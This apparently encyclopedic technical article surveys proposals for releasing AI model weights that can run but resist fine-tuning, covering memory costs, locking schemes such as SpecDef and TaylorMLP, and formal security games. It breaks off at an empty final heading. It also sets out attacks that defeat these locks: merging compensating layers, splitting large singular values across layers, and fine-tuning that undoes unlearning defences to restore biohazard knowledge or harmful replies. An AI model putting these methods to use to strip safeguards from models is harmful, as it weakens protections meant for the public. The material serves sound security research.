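# Releasing AI model weights in forms meant to allow inference but not training

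## What training needs that inference does not

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that turn its input into its output. Developers set these numbers by training. If a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and train it further. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, noted in a report on such models that customizing released weights usually takes much less skill and computing power than training a new model. People customize models for purposes such as adding another language or removing safeguards.

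Some researchers and developers have proposed releasing weights in forms that permit inference, meaning running the trained model with its weights unchanged, but not further training. One motive is commercial, and another is AI safety. A developer may want to publish a model that answers questions without letting others train it into an autonomous agent. The proposals range from coarsely rounding the weights to encrypting them in files that only certain chips can open. All of them depend on how training differs from inference, which a network with two weights is enough to show.

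### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by a second weight w₂ to get its output y. Let w₁ be 0.5 and w₂ be 3. For the input 2, h is 1 and y is 3. This computation is the forward pass, and inference consists of nothing else. (Real networks have billions of weights and put a simple nonlinear function between the layers, but the steps are the same.)

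Now suppose the correct answer was 5. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. With squared error, it is (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient is the set of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and each derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes them by starting at the output and working backwards:

- The loss changes with y at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
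- Since y = w₂h, the loss changes with w₂ at a rate of −4 × h, which is −4.
- By the same equation, the loss changes with h at a rate of −4 × w₂, which is −12.
- Since h = w₁x, the loss changes with w₁ at a rate of −12 × x, which is −24.

Both weights have negative derivatives, so raising either one slightly lowers the loss. The optimizer multiplies each derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.74 and w₂ from 3 to 3.04. A second forward pass gives an output of about 4.50 and a loss of about 0.25. Training repeats this cycle over many examples.

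Inference needed only the input and the weights, and the machine could discard h as soon as it had y. The training step also needed somewhere to store the change, either in the existing weights or in new ones beside them. It needed the stored value of h, an intermediate value called an activation, because the derivative for w₂ is a multiple of h. Finally, it needed a derivative through every layer between the loss and the weight being updated. The −24 for w₁ could be computed only by passing the −4 at the output back through w₂.

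Most large-scale training also needs optimizer state. The popular optimizer Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight, running averages of its past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale each step. In the example here, Adam's first step would move both weights by 0.01, although one gradient is six times the other. Any release that resists gradient-based training has to make one of these requirements impossible or hard to meet.

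### The memory bill for 70 billion weights

A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes (GB). Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which loses some precision. At four bits, the same model takes 35 GB, plus a little for scaling factors.

Training all of a model's weights takes far more memory than holding them. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per weight for Adam with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a 32-bit master copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's two averages. For 70 billion weights that makes 1,120 GB, which is eight times the memory needed to hold the model in 16 bits and 32 times that needed in 4 bits. The exact figure depends on which values are kept and at what precision. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*,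 leave out the master copy and get a minimum of 12 bytes, while *ChunkFT* (2026) keeps the gradients in 32 bits and gets 18.

Quantization also interferes with training more directly. Four bits can represent only sixteen values. If the two weights above could take only multiples of 0.25, the optimizer step would still move w₁ to 0.75, the nearest value to 0.74, but w₂ would round from 3.04 back to 3 and lose its update. The steps in real fine-tuning are typically much smaller than the gaps between four-bit values, so rounding can erase them.

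Adapters get around this by leaving the published weights frozen and adding a small trainable correction beside them. In the two-weight network, the correction could be a number a, starting at zero, so that h = (w₁ + a)x. Its derivative is the same −24, so the step moves a to 0.24 while w₁ stays at 0.5, and the published file does not change. The standard kind of adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 has 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 trainable numbers, or one for every 256 in the original.

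Only the few weights that LoRA adds need optimizer state, so *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) puts the total for LoRA on a frozen 16-bit model at about two bytes per weight. QLoRA uses a frozen four-bit model instead, for which *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) counts half a byte per frozen weight.

| Task | Bytes per weight | Total for 70 billion weights, before activations |
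|---|---|---|
| Run in 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| Run in 4 bits | 0.5 | 35 GB |
| Train all weights with Adam, no master copy | 12 | 840 GB |
| Train all weights with Adam, usual count | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Train all weights with Adam, 32-bit gradients | 18 | 1,260 GB |
| Train adapters on a frozen 16-bit model | about 2 | about 140 GB |
| Train adapters on a frozen 4-bit model | about 0.5 | about 35 GB |

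Training also needs memory for activations, which grows with the amount of text in each step. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports the memory used to train all the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model's 16-bit weights fit in 66 GB, but training used about 82 GB on each of 16 GPUs, or about 1.3 TB in total. Weights, gradients and optimizer state accounted for 525 GB of that total.

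Engineers can reduce these figures by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that this saves more than 80% of activation memory for about 30% more computation. Engineers can also keep the weights and optimizer state in a computer's ordinary memory and send the GPU one layer at a time. Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model this way with a single GPU and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Many engineers are working to reduce the memory that training needs, which could weaken any lock that relies on it.

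### From tool to agent

Agentic training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a project of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, follows the usual sequence. It first trains the base version of Qwen3-8B on about 2.4 billion tokens (word fragments) of tool-use and coding examples, then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a whole task in a sandbox and earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Because that reward arrives only at the end, *Klear-AgentForge* also rewards single correct tool calls on some tasks. The loss is computed from these rewards, and the backward pass and optimizer step then run as they did in the example with two weights.

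Training can require little data. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) used about 400 recorded demonstrations and 2,200 practice tasks to turn a four-billion-parameter model into a browser agent, which completed an average of 68% of tasks across three web benchmarks. Their software-engineering agent required far more data, with 107,000 recorded attempts. The Qwen models they started from already had some training in tool use, so the results probably understate how much training it takes to turn a model that only answers questions into an agent.

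That distance matters to people who want released models to remain tools. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues for "Tool AI", systems that stay under human control because they do not combine autonomy, generality and high capability. It also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that others cannot easily make autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals in the world. It lists hostile actors turning a non-agentic AI into an agent as one way a rogue system could arise.

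Publishing a model's weights increases the worry because the developer cannot recall them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. When an update made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download more than three million times a month. Even if people can only run a model, not train it, on the day of release, they can still try training methods developed later.

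Blocking training, however, would close only one route to turning the Scientist AI into an agent. The system keeps no memory between queries, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a user could convert it into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. This requires no gradient computation.

### Shevlane's proposals for local copies

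The safety case for such releases goes back at least to Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. Shevlane observed that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. He wanted developers to let people use the tool without giving them enough information to build a modified version. That called for controls on how people use a model and on how they modify or reproduce it, since anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls on use.

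Leaving something out of a release is not enough to allow inference while preventing training. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. Shevlane pointed out that users either could not generate text or found substitute code online and had a fully working model.

For models that run on users' own machines, he collected techniques from a small technical literature, some of which is about protecting intellectual property. One technique, from 2018, is to train a smaller, simpler network on the original's outputs. The new network conceals the original's structure and is less suited to fine-tuning. Another is to train the model to perform well only with a secret key, which the developer can keep in trusted hardware. He added two general defences against software piracy: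 compiling the model to binary form, and building it into hardware that users cannot easily access, as in a self-driving car.

MimosaNet, a technique from 2019, adds weights that don't affect the output until someone changes them. A crude version for the two-weight network would add 1,000 × (a − b) to the output, with a and b both equal to 1. Inference would still give 3. But the derivatives for a and b would be −4,000 and +4,000, so the earlier training step would move a to 41 and b to −39, and the output would jump to about 80,000. An attacker who spots the pair can freeze or delete it, so a serious version has to hide it well.

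Shevlane warned that a motivated attacker might recover a compiled model, and he called control over local copies "an uphill struggle". He preferred to keep models on the developer's servers and saw a need for local techniques mainly where that is impossible, as in a car that cannot rely on an internet connection.

### The forms of release

Current proposals and products fall into five forms, though a single release can combine several.

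| Form | What the user receives | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized | Weights rounded to a few bits | The exact original values |
| Compiled | A file or program for one kind of device or runtime | The editable description of the network, and usually any code for a backward pass |
| Disguised | Other numbers, computed from the weights, that yield the same outputs | The weights themselves |
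| Rebuilt | A different network with nearly the same behaviour, fully readable | The original network, which is cheaper to train |
| Hardware-locked | Encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware | Every readable weight |

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TaylorMLP, a scheme that disguises the weights. In place of the weights of certain layers, the developer publishes coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function. The user computes outputs from the coefficients, up to about eight times more slowly than with the original weights. The slowdown is meant to separate a free version from a licensed one.

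Rebuilding a model can increase the memory that training needs for activations, the intermediate values each layer computes. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) replaces certain layers with much deeper stacks of thin layers that have about as many weights in total. Inference can discard activations as it goes, so the extra depth adds little to its memory use, but training has to store or recompute them all. Hardware locks withhold the most, because the readable weights exist only inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the machine's owner.

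### Three different goals

Discussions of these schemes often conflate three goals: hiding the original weights, making training impossible, and making training expensive. A scheme can achieve one without the others.

Yang and colleagues define weight hiding as a game. The developer transforms the weights W into a released version W′, and an adversary who sees W′ wins by producing a close enough guess of W. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. Yang and colleagues consider this standard too weak for practical use because many attacks do not need the original weights.

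Hiding the original weights does not by itself prevent training, as the two-weight network shows. Suppose its developer publishes the weights 1 and 1.5 instead of 0.5 and 3. The product is the same, so every output is the same, and nobody can tell from the file which of infinitely many pairs was the original. Yet one training step with the same learning rate still cuts the loss from 4 to about 2.1. With a rebuilt model, by contrast, the developer can publish every number and still hope that the model will be expensive to train.

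Nothing can make training impossible for a model that people can run freely. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that an attacker can always use distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first using only its outputs. They put the cost of distillation at the same order as training a comparable model from scratch, so no lock can raise an attacker's costs beyond that. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from experience with safeguards. They find that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes safeguards, so protection can only make the work more laborious.

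That leaves the price. Sakamoto and colleagues measure it with a locking factor, κ. Let C(f → p) be the lowest cost, in GPU-hours, of bringing the original model f to performance p on some task, and let C(g → p) be the same for the locked model g. The lock has factor κ if

C(g → p) ≥ κ × C(f → p)

for every task and every level of performance, while the locked model's own loss on each task stays within a small tolerance of the original's. The cost is that of the cheapest method available to an adaptive attacker, someone who knows exactly how the lock works, and it includes any failed trials along the way.

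If adapting the original takes 100 GPU-hours, a factor of ten raises that to 1,000, which would deter many hobbyists but few companies. The factor also covers only one adaptation by one attacker. Sakamoto and colleagues note that one party could instead recover an unlocked model and share it, and anyone with a copy could then adapt it with no more compute than the original needs.

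## Theory: can weights be rewritten so that they run but do not train?

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and some are much harder to train than others. A developer could look for a set that gives the right outputs but that an optimizer cannot train effectively. Two groups have proposed formal definitions for judging such attempts, one based on how much a release reveals and the other on how hard it is to adapt.

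### Three games about secrecy

Yang and colleagues define a weight release scheme as five algorithms. Train turns a dataset into weights W, and Run uses W to compute an output from an input. KGen creates a private key for the developer and a public key for users, though some schemes need neither. Release uses the private key to turn W into the published weights W′, and users compute outputs from W′ with Run′. The scheme is correct if the outputs of Run′ always match those of Run within a small tolerance.

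Security depends on how often an adversary with limited computing power can win a game. There are three:

| Game | What the adversary receives | How the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | W′ and the public key | Produces weights very close to W |
| Efficient inference | W′, the public key and an input | Produces the output of Run′ with less computation than Run′ needs |
| Indistinguishability | W′, the public key and two candidate originals, W₀ and W₁ | Names the candidate that W′ came from |

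Passing the weight-recovery game is weak evidence that a scheme is secure, because training is random and the adversary never sees the dataset, which makes W hard to determine even with unlimited computing power. The game is more informative when a scheme fails, and Yang and colleagues use it mainly to show that a scheme is broken, as they did with TaylorMLP.

The efficient-inference game suits schemes that deliberately slow down the published version. It needs a cap on the adversary's computation, because otherwise the adversary could distil W′ into a faster model. The adversary could even win by quantizing W′, if that sped up inference and left the output close enough.

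The indistinguishability game comes from the theory of encryption. Here the adversary is given two different sets of weights trained on the same data and must name the right one. Its advantage is 2 × |p − ½|, where p is the chance that it names the right one, so random guessing gives 0 and always being right gives 1.

Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in either of the last two games is also secure against weight recovery, because an adversary who could recover W from W′ could win either game. In the efficient-inference game, the adversary recovers W and runs it in the ordinary, faster way. In the indistinguishability game, the adversary recovers the weights, answers W₀ if they match W₀, and otherwise answers W₁. If recovery works 40% of the time, this adversary is right in 40% of the cases where the answer is W₀ and in practically all of those where it is W₁. That makes 70% overall,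 an advantage of 0.4.

The first proof assumes that one slow run of W′ takes much more compute than recovering the weights and running them once. Recovery will often take more compute than a single run. An attacker with many inputs still saves compute by recovering the weights, since this happens only once, but the game as written counts only one input.

The indistinguishability game has a different problem in that its requirement is almost too strong to meet. The adversary holds W₀, W₁ and W′ and can run all three on the same input. A correct scheme makes W′ agree with its source, while two separately trained models usually differ on some inputs, so the adversary can compare outputs to identify the source. Preventing this would require limiting the adversary's computation so tightly that it couldn't run a few forward passes.

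More importantly for releases that are meant to resist training, none of the three games involves training.

### The cost of the cheapest attack

The locking factor κ deals with training directly by comparing the resources needed to adapt the locked model with those needed to adapt the original. Sakamoto and colleagues assume an attacker who lacks only the developer's private information, such as the random choices made during locking. This assumption follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

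The definition excludes attackers who have the resources to pretrain or distil a comparable model. It doesn't limit the resources the developer can use for locking, because the developer locks the model only once.

Experiments can show that a claimed locking factor is too high but can't confirm it, because κ depends on the attack that takes the least compute, and that attack may not have been tried. If adapting the original takes 10 GPU-hours and the best of five attacks on the locked model takes 80, then κ is at most 8. A sixth attack that takes 11 GPU-hours would lower that bound to 1.1. To prove a lower bound on κ, a developer would need an argument that covers every possible attack.

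Part of a lock's factor can come from making good settings hard to find, because the cost includes failed trials. A model that trains at only one learning rate in twenty costs more to adapt than one that trains at most of them, at least until somebody publishes the rate that works.

### Scaling two layers in opposite directions

The simplest rewrite divides one layer's weights by a number and multiplies the next layer's weights by the same number. In the two-weight network, w₁ was 0.5 and w₂ was 3. Dividing w₁ by 100 and multiplying w₂ by 100 gives 0.005 and 300, and the input 2 still produces the output 3.

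The rewrite does change training. With a correct answer of 5, the derivative for w₁ is now −4 × 300 × 2 = −2,400, and the derivative for w₂ is −4 × 0.01 = −0.04. One training step at the learning rate that worked before, 0.01, moves w₁ from 0.005 to about 24, and the output jumps from 3 to about 14,400.

The problem can be seen in the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. These measure curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In this network, the curvature along w₁ is 2(w₂x)² and the curvature along w₂ is 2(w₁x)². Scaling raises the first from 72 to 720,000 and lowers the second from 2 to 0.0002. With the cross terms included, the Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its steepest curvature to its shallowest, rises from about 41 to about 4 billion, a factor of 100⁴.

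Sakamoto and colleagues prove the same growth for matrix factorization, the problem of finding two matrices whose product equals a given matrix M. If W₁ becomes W₁/a and W₂ becomes aW₂, the curvature with respect to the first matrix grows by a² and the curvature with respect to the second shrinks by a². The condition number is then at least

a⁴ × σ²max(W₂) / σ²min(W₁),

where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its most and least stretched directions.

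They tested this on random 64-by-64 matrices with a = 100. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates. At the third, it stalled at a loss orders of magnitude higher than without the scaling. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, which partly corrects for the imbalance, so it converged at all three rates, though more slowly than without the scaling.

A bad condition number does not always slow training. With a learning rate of 1/720,000, the scaled two-weight network reaches the output 5 in a single step. That step moves w₁ to about 0.0083 and leaves w₂ almost unchanged, which is enough to fit one example. Training slows when a task also requires movement in the shallow directions. In the matrix test, the shrunken matrix settled quickly, but the enlarged one barely moved.

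In a real network, the trick is exact only if multiplying the input of the nonlinear function between the layers by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. This is true of ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

An attacker who knows about the trick can undo it without a clever optimizer. The weights 0.005 and 300 are conspicuously unbalanced, and resetting both to 1.22, the square root of their product, keeps the outputs the same and makes the network easy to train. With full matrices, the attacker compares the overall size of the weights in each layer and rescales the layers to match. This takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning, so κ stays close to 1.

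### Inserting a matrix that cancels

Instead of scaling by a single number, a developer can use a whole matrix. Where one matrix multiplication directly follows another, the developer picks any invertible matrix A and publishes AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ in place of W₁ and W₂. The product stays the same, because (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, have such pairs in their attention layers, such as the value and output projections.

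Let W₁ be the identity matrix, let W₂ be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, and let A have rows (1, 100) and (0, 1). The first published matrix is then A itself, and the second has rows (3, −300) and (0, 2). Both look strange, and a small change to either can have a large effect on the output. Unlike scaling by a single number, mixing directions may not noticeably change the overall size of the weights.

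The attacker can ignore A, because multiplying the two published matrices cancels it and gives back the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2. The attacker then applies a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values, here 3 and 2. Giving each new matrix the square roots of those factors, about 1.73 and 1.41, produces a balanced pair. The result is the same whatever A was, so even a secret, carefully chosen A adds no protection.

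Sakamoto and colleagues conclude from the two cases that an informed attacker can detect any known change to the weights that preserves the function and reverse it with negligible effort. These changes are simple ones, such as scaling, reordering neurons and inserting invertible matrices.

### Why steep losses force small steps

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, is the most developed attempt to use such rewritings to prevent training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and proves that it cannot stop a determined attacker.

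They start from the link between curvature and learning rate. Take a single weight θ with the loss ½Lθ², which has curvature L and its minimum at zero. The gradient is Lθ, so a step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηL. If η is 1/L, the weight reaches zero in one step. If η is 1.5/L, it overshoots and ends up half as far from zero on the other side. If η is above 2/L, each step moves the weight further from zero, and training diverges.

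A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, but plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them. The direction with the highest curvature limits that rate, so the weights move slowly along the flatter ones. Let L be the largest curvature and D the distance from the starting weights to the solution. By standard results, plain gradient descent on a smooth loss is guaranteed to bring the gradient below ε within (LD/ε)² steps. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Nesterov's accelerated method comes within ε of the lowest loss in about √(2LD²/ε) steps, and no method that uses only gradients can guarantee a better rate. If L rises by a factor of a million, the first number of steps rises by a factor of a trillion and the second by a factor of a thousand.

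These guarantees are for the worst-case loss function of a given curvature, so they don't prove that a particular steep network must train slowly. The scaled two-weight network is steep, yet it fitted its example in one step. Experiments are needed to tell whether the theory carries over to language models.

Rosati and colleagues settled on curvature after ruling out two other ways to slow training. A developer could put the weights in a trap, a point where every small change makes the loss worse. But in deep networks bad traps are rare and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training steps. A developer could also try to increase D, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks.

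The Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute in full, so a developer needs another way to control curvature. The two-weight network suggests one, since the curvature along w₁ was 2(w₂x)² and making w₂ larger increases it. Rosati and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks, where the largest curvature is at least the product of the top singular value of a chosen weight matrix and factors for the neighbouring layers and for how well their directions line up. In small three-layer networks with random weights, they set one singular value to 1,000. The lower bound on curvature then averaged 309, and the measured curvature averaged 580.

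### How SpecDef works

SpecDef enlarges some singular values of a weight matrix and adds a layer that scales the same directions back down. For example, if a diagonal matrix has entries 3 and 2, and SpecDef multiplies only the largest singular value by 1,000, the published matrix has 3,000 and 2 on its diagonal, and the layer added after it has 0.001 and 1. Together they compute the same output as the original matrix, but the loss is far steeper.

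The choice of the multiplier α depends on the smallest learning rate at which a model still learns. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models learn nothing useful below about 10⁻⁶, so they suggest starting with α at the reciprocal, one million. This is meant to make training diverge at any learning rate large enough for the model to learn. In practice, much smaller multipliers were often enough.

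The procedure runs once before release and needs no training. It took less than 15 seconds on ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters. Applying it to every layer can double the model's size, so most of the experiments changed only the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen weight matrices.

Ordinary use hardly changed. Even with a multiplier of one billion, no score on four general benchmarks moved by more than one point.

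### What happened when attackers trained the locked models

Rosati and colleagues ran two kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. In the first, they started with a version that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. This version scored 20% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and they tried to raise its score above 60%. In the second, they trained the model on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, until a classifier judged more than 60% of its replies harmful.

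They tried five learning rates, with three runs at each. They counted a run as diverged once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. They treated divergence as a success for the lock, reasoning that an attacker wants a working model.

| Multiplier | Relearning biology | Learning harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lock) | Succeeds in 26 to 120 steps on average | Succeeds in 40 to 293 steps on average |
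| 1,000 | All runs diverge at four of five learning rates | Some runs diverge at every rate, but not all |
| 10,000 | All runs diverge at every rate | All runs diverge at one of five rates |
| 1,000,000 | All runs diverge at every rate | All runs diverge at every rate |

Most of the diverging runs failed within 10 to 20 steps. For comparison, Rosati and colleagues ran the biology test on ten earlier defences. Fine-tuning at the highest learning rate overcame all ten in 20 to 126 steps.

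A multiplier too small to make training diverge can speed it up instead, because larger singular values also mean larger gradients. At the lowest learning rate, the unlocked Llama model took 293 steps to reach the harmfulness target. With a multiplier of 10,000, runs at that rate ended after 13 steps on average, some because they diverged and the rest because they reached the target.

The same thing happened in LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b. The unlocked model needed 580 steps at the lowest learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs at that rate ended after 16 steps on average, and again some succeeded while others collapsed. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged at all three learning rates tested.

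Rosati and colleagues turned this side effect into an attack. They applied SpecDef, with a multiplier of only 10, to models protected by earlier defences that had resisted fine-tuning for 510 steps at a low learning rate. Fine-tuning then overcame RMU, an unlearning method, in 23 steps, and RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material, in 26. These defences seem to work by leaving the loss unusually flat in the directions that matter for the harmful task, not by enlarging singular values. SpecDef undoes this by making the loss steeper.

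An attacker can also respond to a high multiplier by lowering the learning rate. The clearest measurements come from a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which researchers had removed Van Gogh's style. With a multiplier of 10,000 on all 48 matrices that connect text to image, the lock held at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above. At 10⁻⁶, the attack restored the style as fully as it did on an unlocked model. A multiplier of 100,000 protected the model down to 10⁻⁶, and a multiplier of one million protected it down to 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate tested. So each tenfold cut in the learning rate required a tenfold larger multiplier.

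Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on Llama against three optimizers that estimate curvature and adjust their steps to it. Each diverged in every run once the multiplier was high enough: Sophia at 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000 and Muon at 100,000. At a multiplier of 1,000 and its highest learning rate, Muon reached the biology target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the unlocked model.

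### Merging the layers

All these attackers tried to train the published network as it was. Someone who knows how SpecDef works can remove the lock much more simply, by multiplying each enlarged matrix by its compensating layer, because there is no nonlinear function between them. In the small example, 3,000 × 0.001 is 3 and 2 × 1 is 2, which restores the original matrix. This takes one matrix multiplication per locked layer and no training. Rosati and colleagues concede this and do not try to disguise the extra layers.

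A developer could hide the compensation by folding it into the next ordinary layer. This works only if the nonlinear function between the layers preserves scaling, as ReLU does, and most current language models use other functions. Folding is also possible where two matrices follow each other directly, but a singular value decomposition of their product undoes it, as it does with the inserted matrix A.

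SpecDef's locking factor, as Sakamoto and colleagues define it, is therefore about 1, even though the uninformed attacks failed dramatically. Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the lock, and security, where somebody is. They see a use for SpecDef for safety, for example to keep a company from accidentally removing a model's safeguards while adapting it. But SpecDef blocks training on all data, so the company could not adapt the model at all without removing the lock.

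### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues prove that SpecDef would not be enough even if nobody could find its extra layers, because an attacker can spread a large singular value over several layers.

Suppose a matrix has a largest singular value of 10⁶. The attacker can use its singular value decomposition to replace it with three matrices applied in sequence, each with a largest singular value of 100. The three multiply to the original matrix (100 × 100 × 100 = 10⁶), so the outputs stay the same. In general, if M is the largest singular value in a network with n layers, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers. For k = 3 and n = 32, that is at most 64 extra layers.

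To keep every singular value at 100, the attacker has to replace each original matrix with three if M is 10⁶, four if it is 10⁸, and six if it is 10¹². This favours the attacker, because the developer has to multiply M by 100 to make the attacker add one more matrix per layer.

A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. It assumes that a network's inputs have limited size and that its nonlinear functions don't amplify their inputs much, which holds approximately for standard architectures. Under those assumptions, a rewriting can raise the loss's curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. Any lock that works by raising the curvature is therefore vulnerable to the same attack.

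Rosati and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with a single locked layer, using the biology test and one learning rate:

| Multiplier | Extra layers needed | Multiplier left in each factor | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lock) | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 10⁵ | 1 | about 316 | 130 |
| 10⁶ | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10⁹ | 3 | about 178 | 30 |

With one layer fewer than the number shown, each locked model still diverged.

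The attack takes more memory and computation when the developer has locked every layer, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply into very large activations and gradients. On SmolLM2-360M, a small open-weight model, SpecDef itself raised the number of parameters from 360 million to 876 million. The attacker then had to enlarge the model by a further factor of about four to undo a multiplier of 100,000, about six for one million, and about ten for ten million. Rosati and colleagues report that memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

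Those are real costs, but they are modest ones, and the attacker pays even this much only if merging the layers is impossible.

The theorem covers locks that make an attacker take more steps, but not locks that make each step require more compute or that keep the attacker from obtaining the weights.

### Why the locked weights survive rounding badly

When Rosati and colleagues also tried to break SpecDef by quantizing the weights to round away their odd structure, they wrecked the model. A matrix with two rows shows why.

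The matrix with rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5) has singular values 3 and 2, but unlike in the diagonal example, every entry mixes both. Multiplying the larger singular value by one million changes the rows to (1,500,001, 1,499,999) and (1,499,999, 1,500,001). The matrix's effect in its second direction now depends on a difference of 2 between numbers of about 1.5 million. Four-bit storage has only sixteen values for the whole range, so all four entries round to the same number. The compensating layer then shrinks the first direction back to its proper size, but the second is lost. For the input (1, −1), the original matrix gives (2, −2) and the rounded version gives (0, 0).

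This protects the lock from careless attackers, but it also hinders honest users, many of whom need a four-bit version to run a model on their own hardware. The obvious remedy is to merge each enlarged matrix with its compensating layer before rounding, which removes the lock and leaves an ordinary matrix that quantizes normally.

### Searching for weights that resist training

All the rewritings so far follow a formula, and an attacker who knows the formula can reverse it. A developer might instead try to use training to find weights that resist further training. The attacker would then have no formula to reverse, and the exact configuration would serve as the secret.

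Sakamoto and colleagues consider two versions of this idea. The first is to train a barrier, a module between two layers that makes gradients explode or vanish as they pass back through it. The barrier has to be inseparable from the rest of the model, or the attacker will cut it out. The usual way to do this is to train a new module to imitate an existing one, but such imitations tend to be smooth and let gradients through. A barrier that is both well hidden and effective also makes it harder for the developer to preserve the model's quality.

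In the other version, the developer optimizes for untrainability directly, looking for weights that maximize Ω, some measure of how hard the model is to fine-tune, while keeping the loss within a small tolerance of the original. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that this is self-defeating because the developer has to use gradients to reach weights where gradients stop working, so each bit of progress makes the next one harder. Any gradient information that lets the developer continue is also available to the attacker.

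They tested the argument on a two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The optimization aimed to increase Ω while keeping the network's outputs close to the original ones, and a coefficient λ set the balance between these aims. Measuring fine-tuning difficulty takes a lot of computation, so they used two simpler stand-ins for Ω: the distance from the original weights, and the total curvature of the loss, which is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

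The search covered 29 values of λ and three learning rates. The network never reached a high Ω while keeping its original function. Small values of λ left the weights almost unchanged, and larger ones damaged the outputs. Applying the curvature penalty to only the first layer, or to a random 10% or 50% of the weights, made no difference.

Yet suitable weights exist, because dividing the first layer by a and multiplying the second by a preserves every output exactly and can make both stand-ins arbitrarily large. Gradient descent starting from the trained network did not reach them.

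The experiment supports the argument but does not prove it. The network was tiny, and the search used only plain gradient descent with a cap on the size of the gradient. Neither stand-in directly measures how difficult fine-tuning is. Sakamoto and colleagues reason that if the search fails on these easier goals, it is unlikely to succeed on the real one. This is plausible, but a better search method might succeed.

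The argument also does not rule out a one-way construction, which is easy to build and hard to reverse. Cryptography depends on such constructions, and cryptographic obfuscation would try to extend them to whole programs. But with the rewritings that researchers have analysed so far, a developer must choose between weights that follow from a formula, which an attacker can undo, and weights that the developer's own optimizer cannot reach. Sakamoto and colleagues responded by changing the network's architecture, instead of looking for hard-to-train weights, so that every backward pass takes more computation.

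## Experiments: fine-tuning models stored in four bits or fewer

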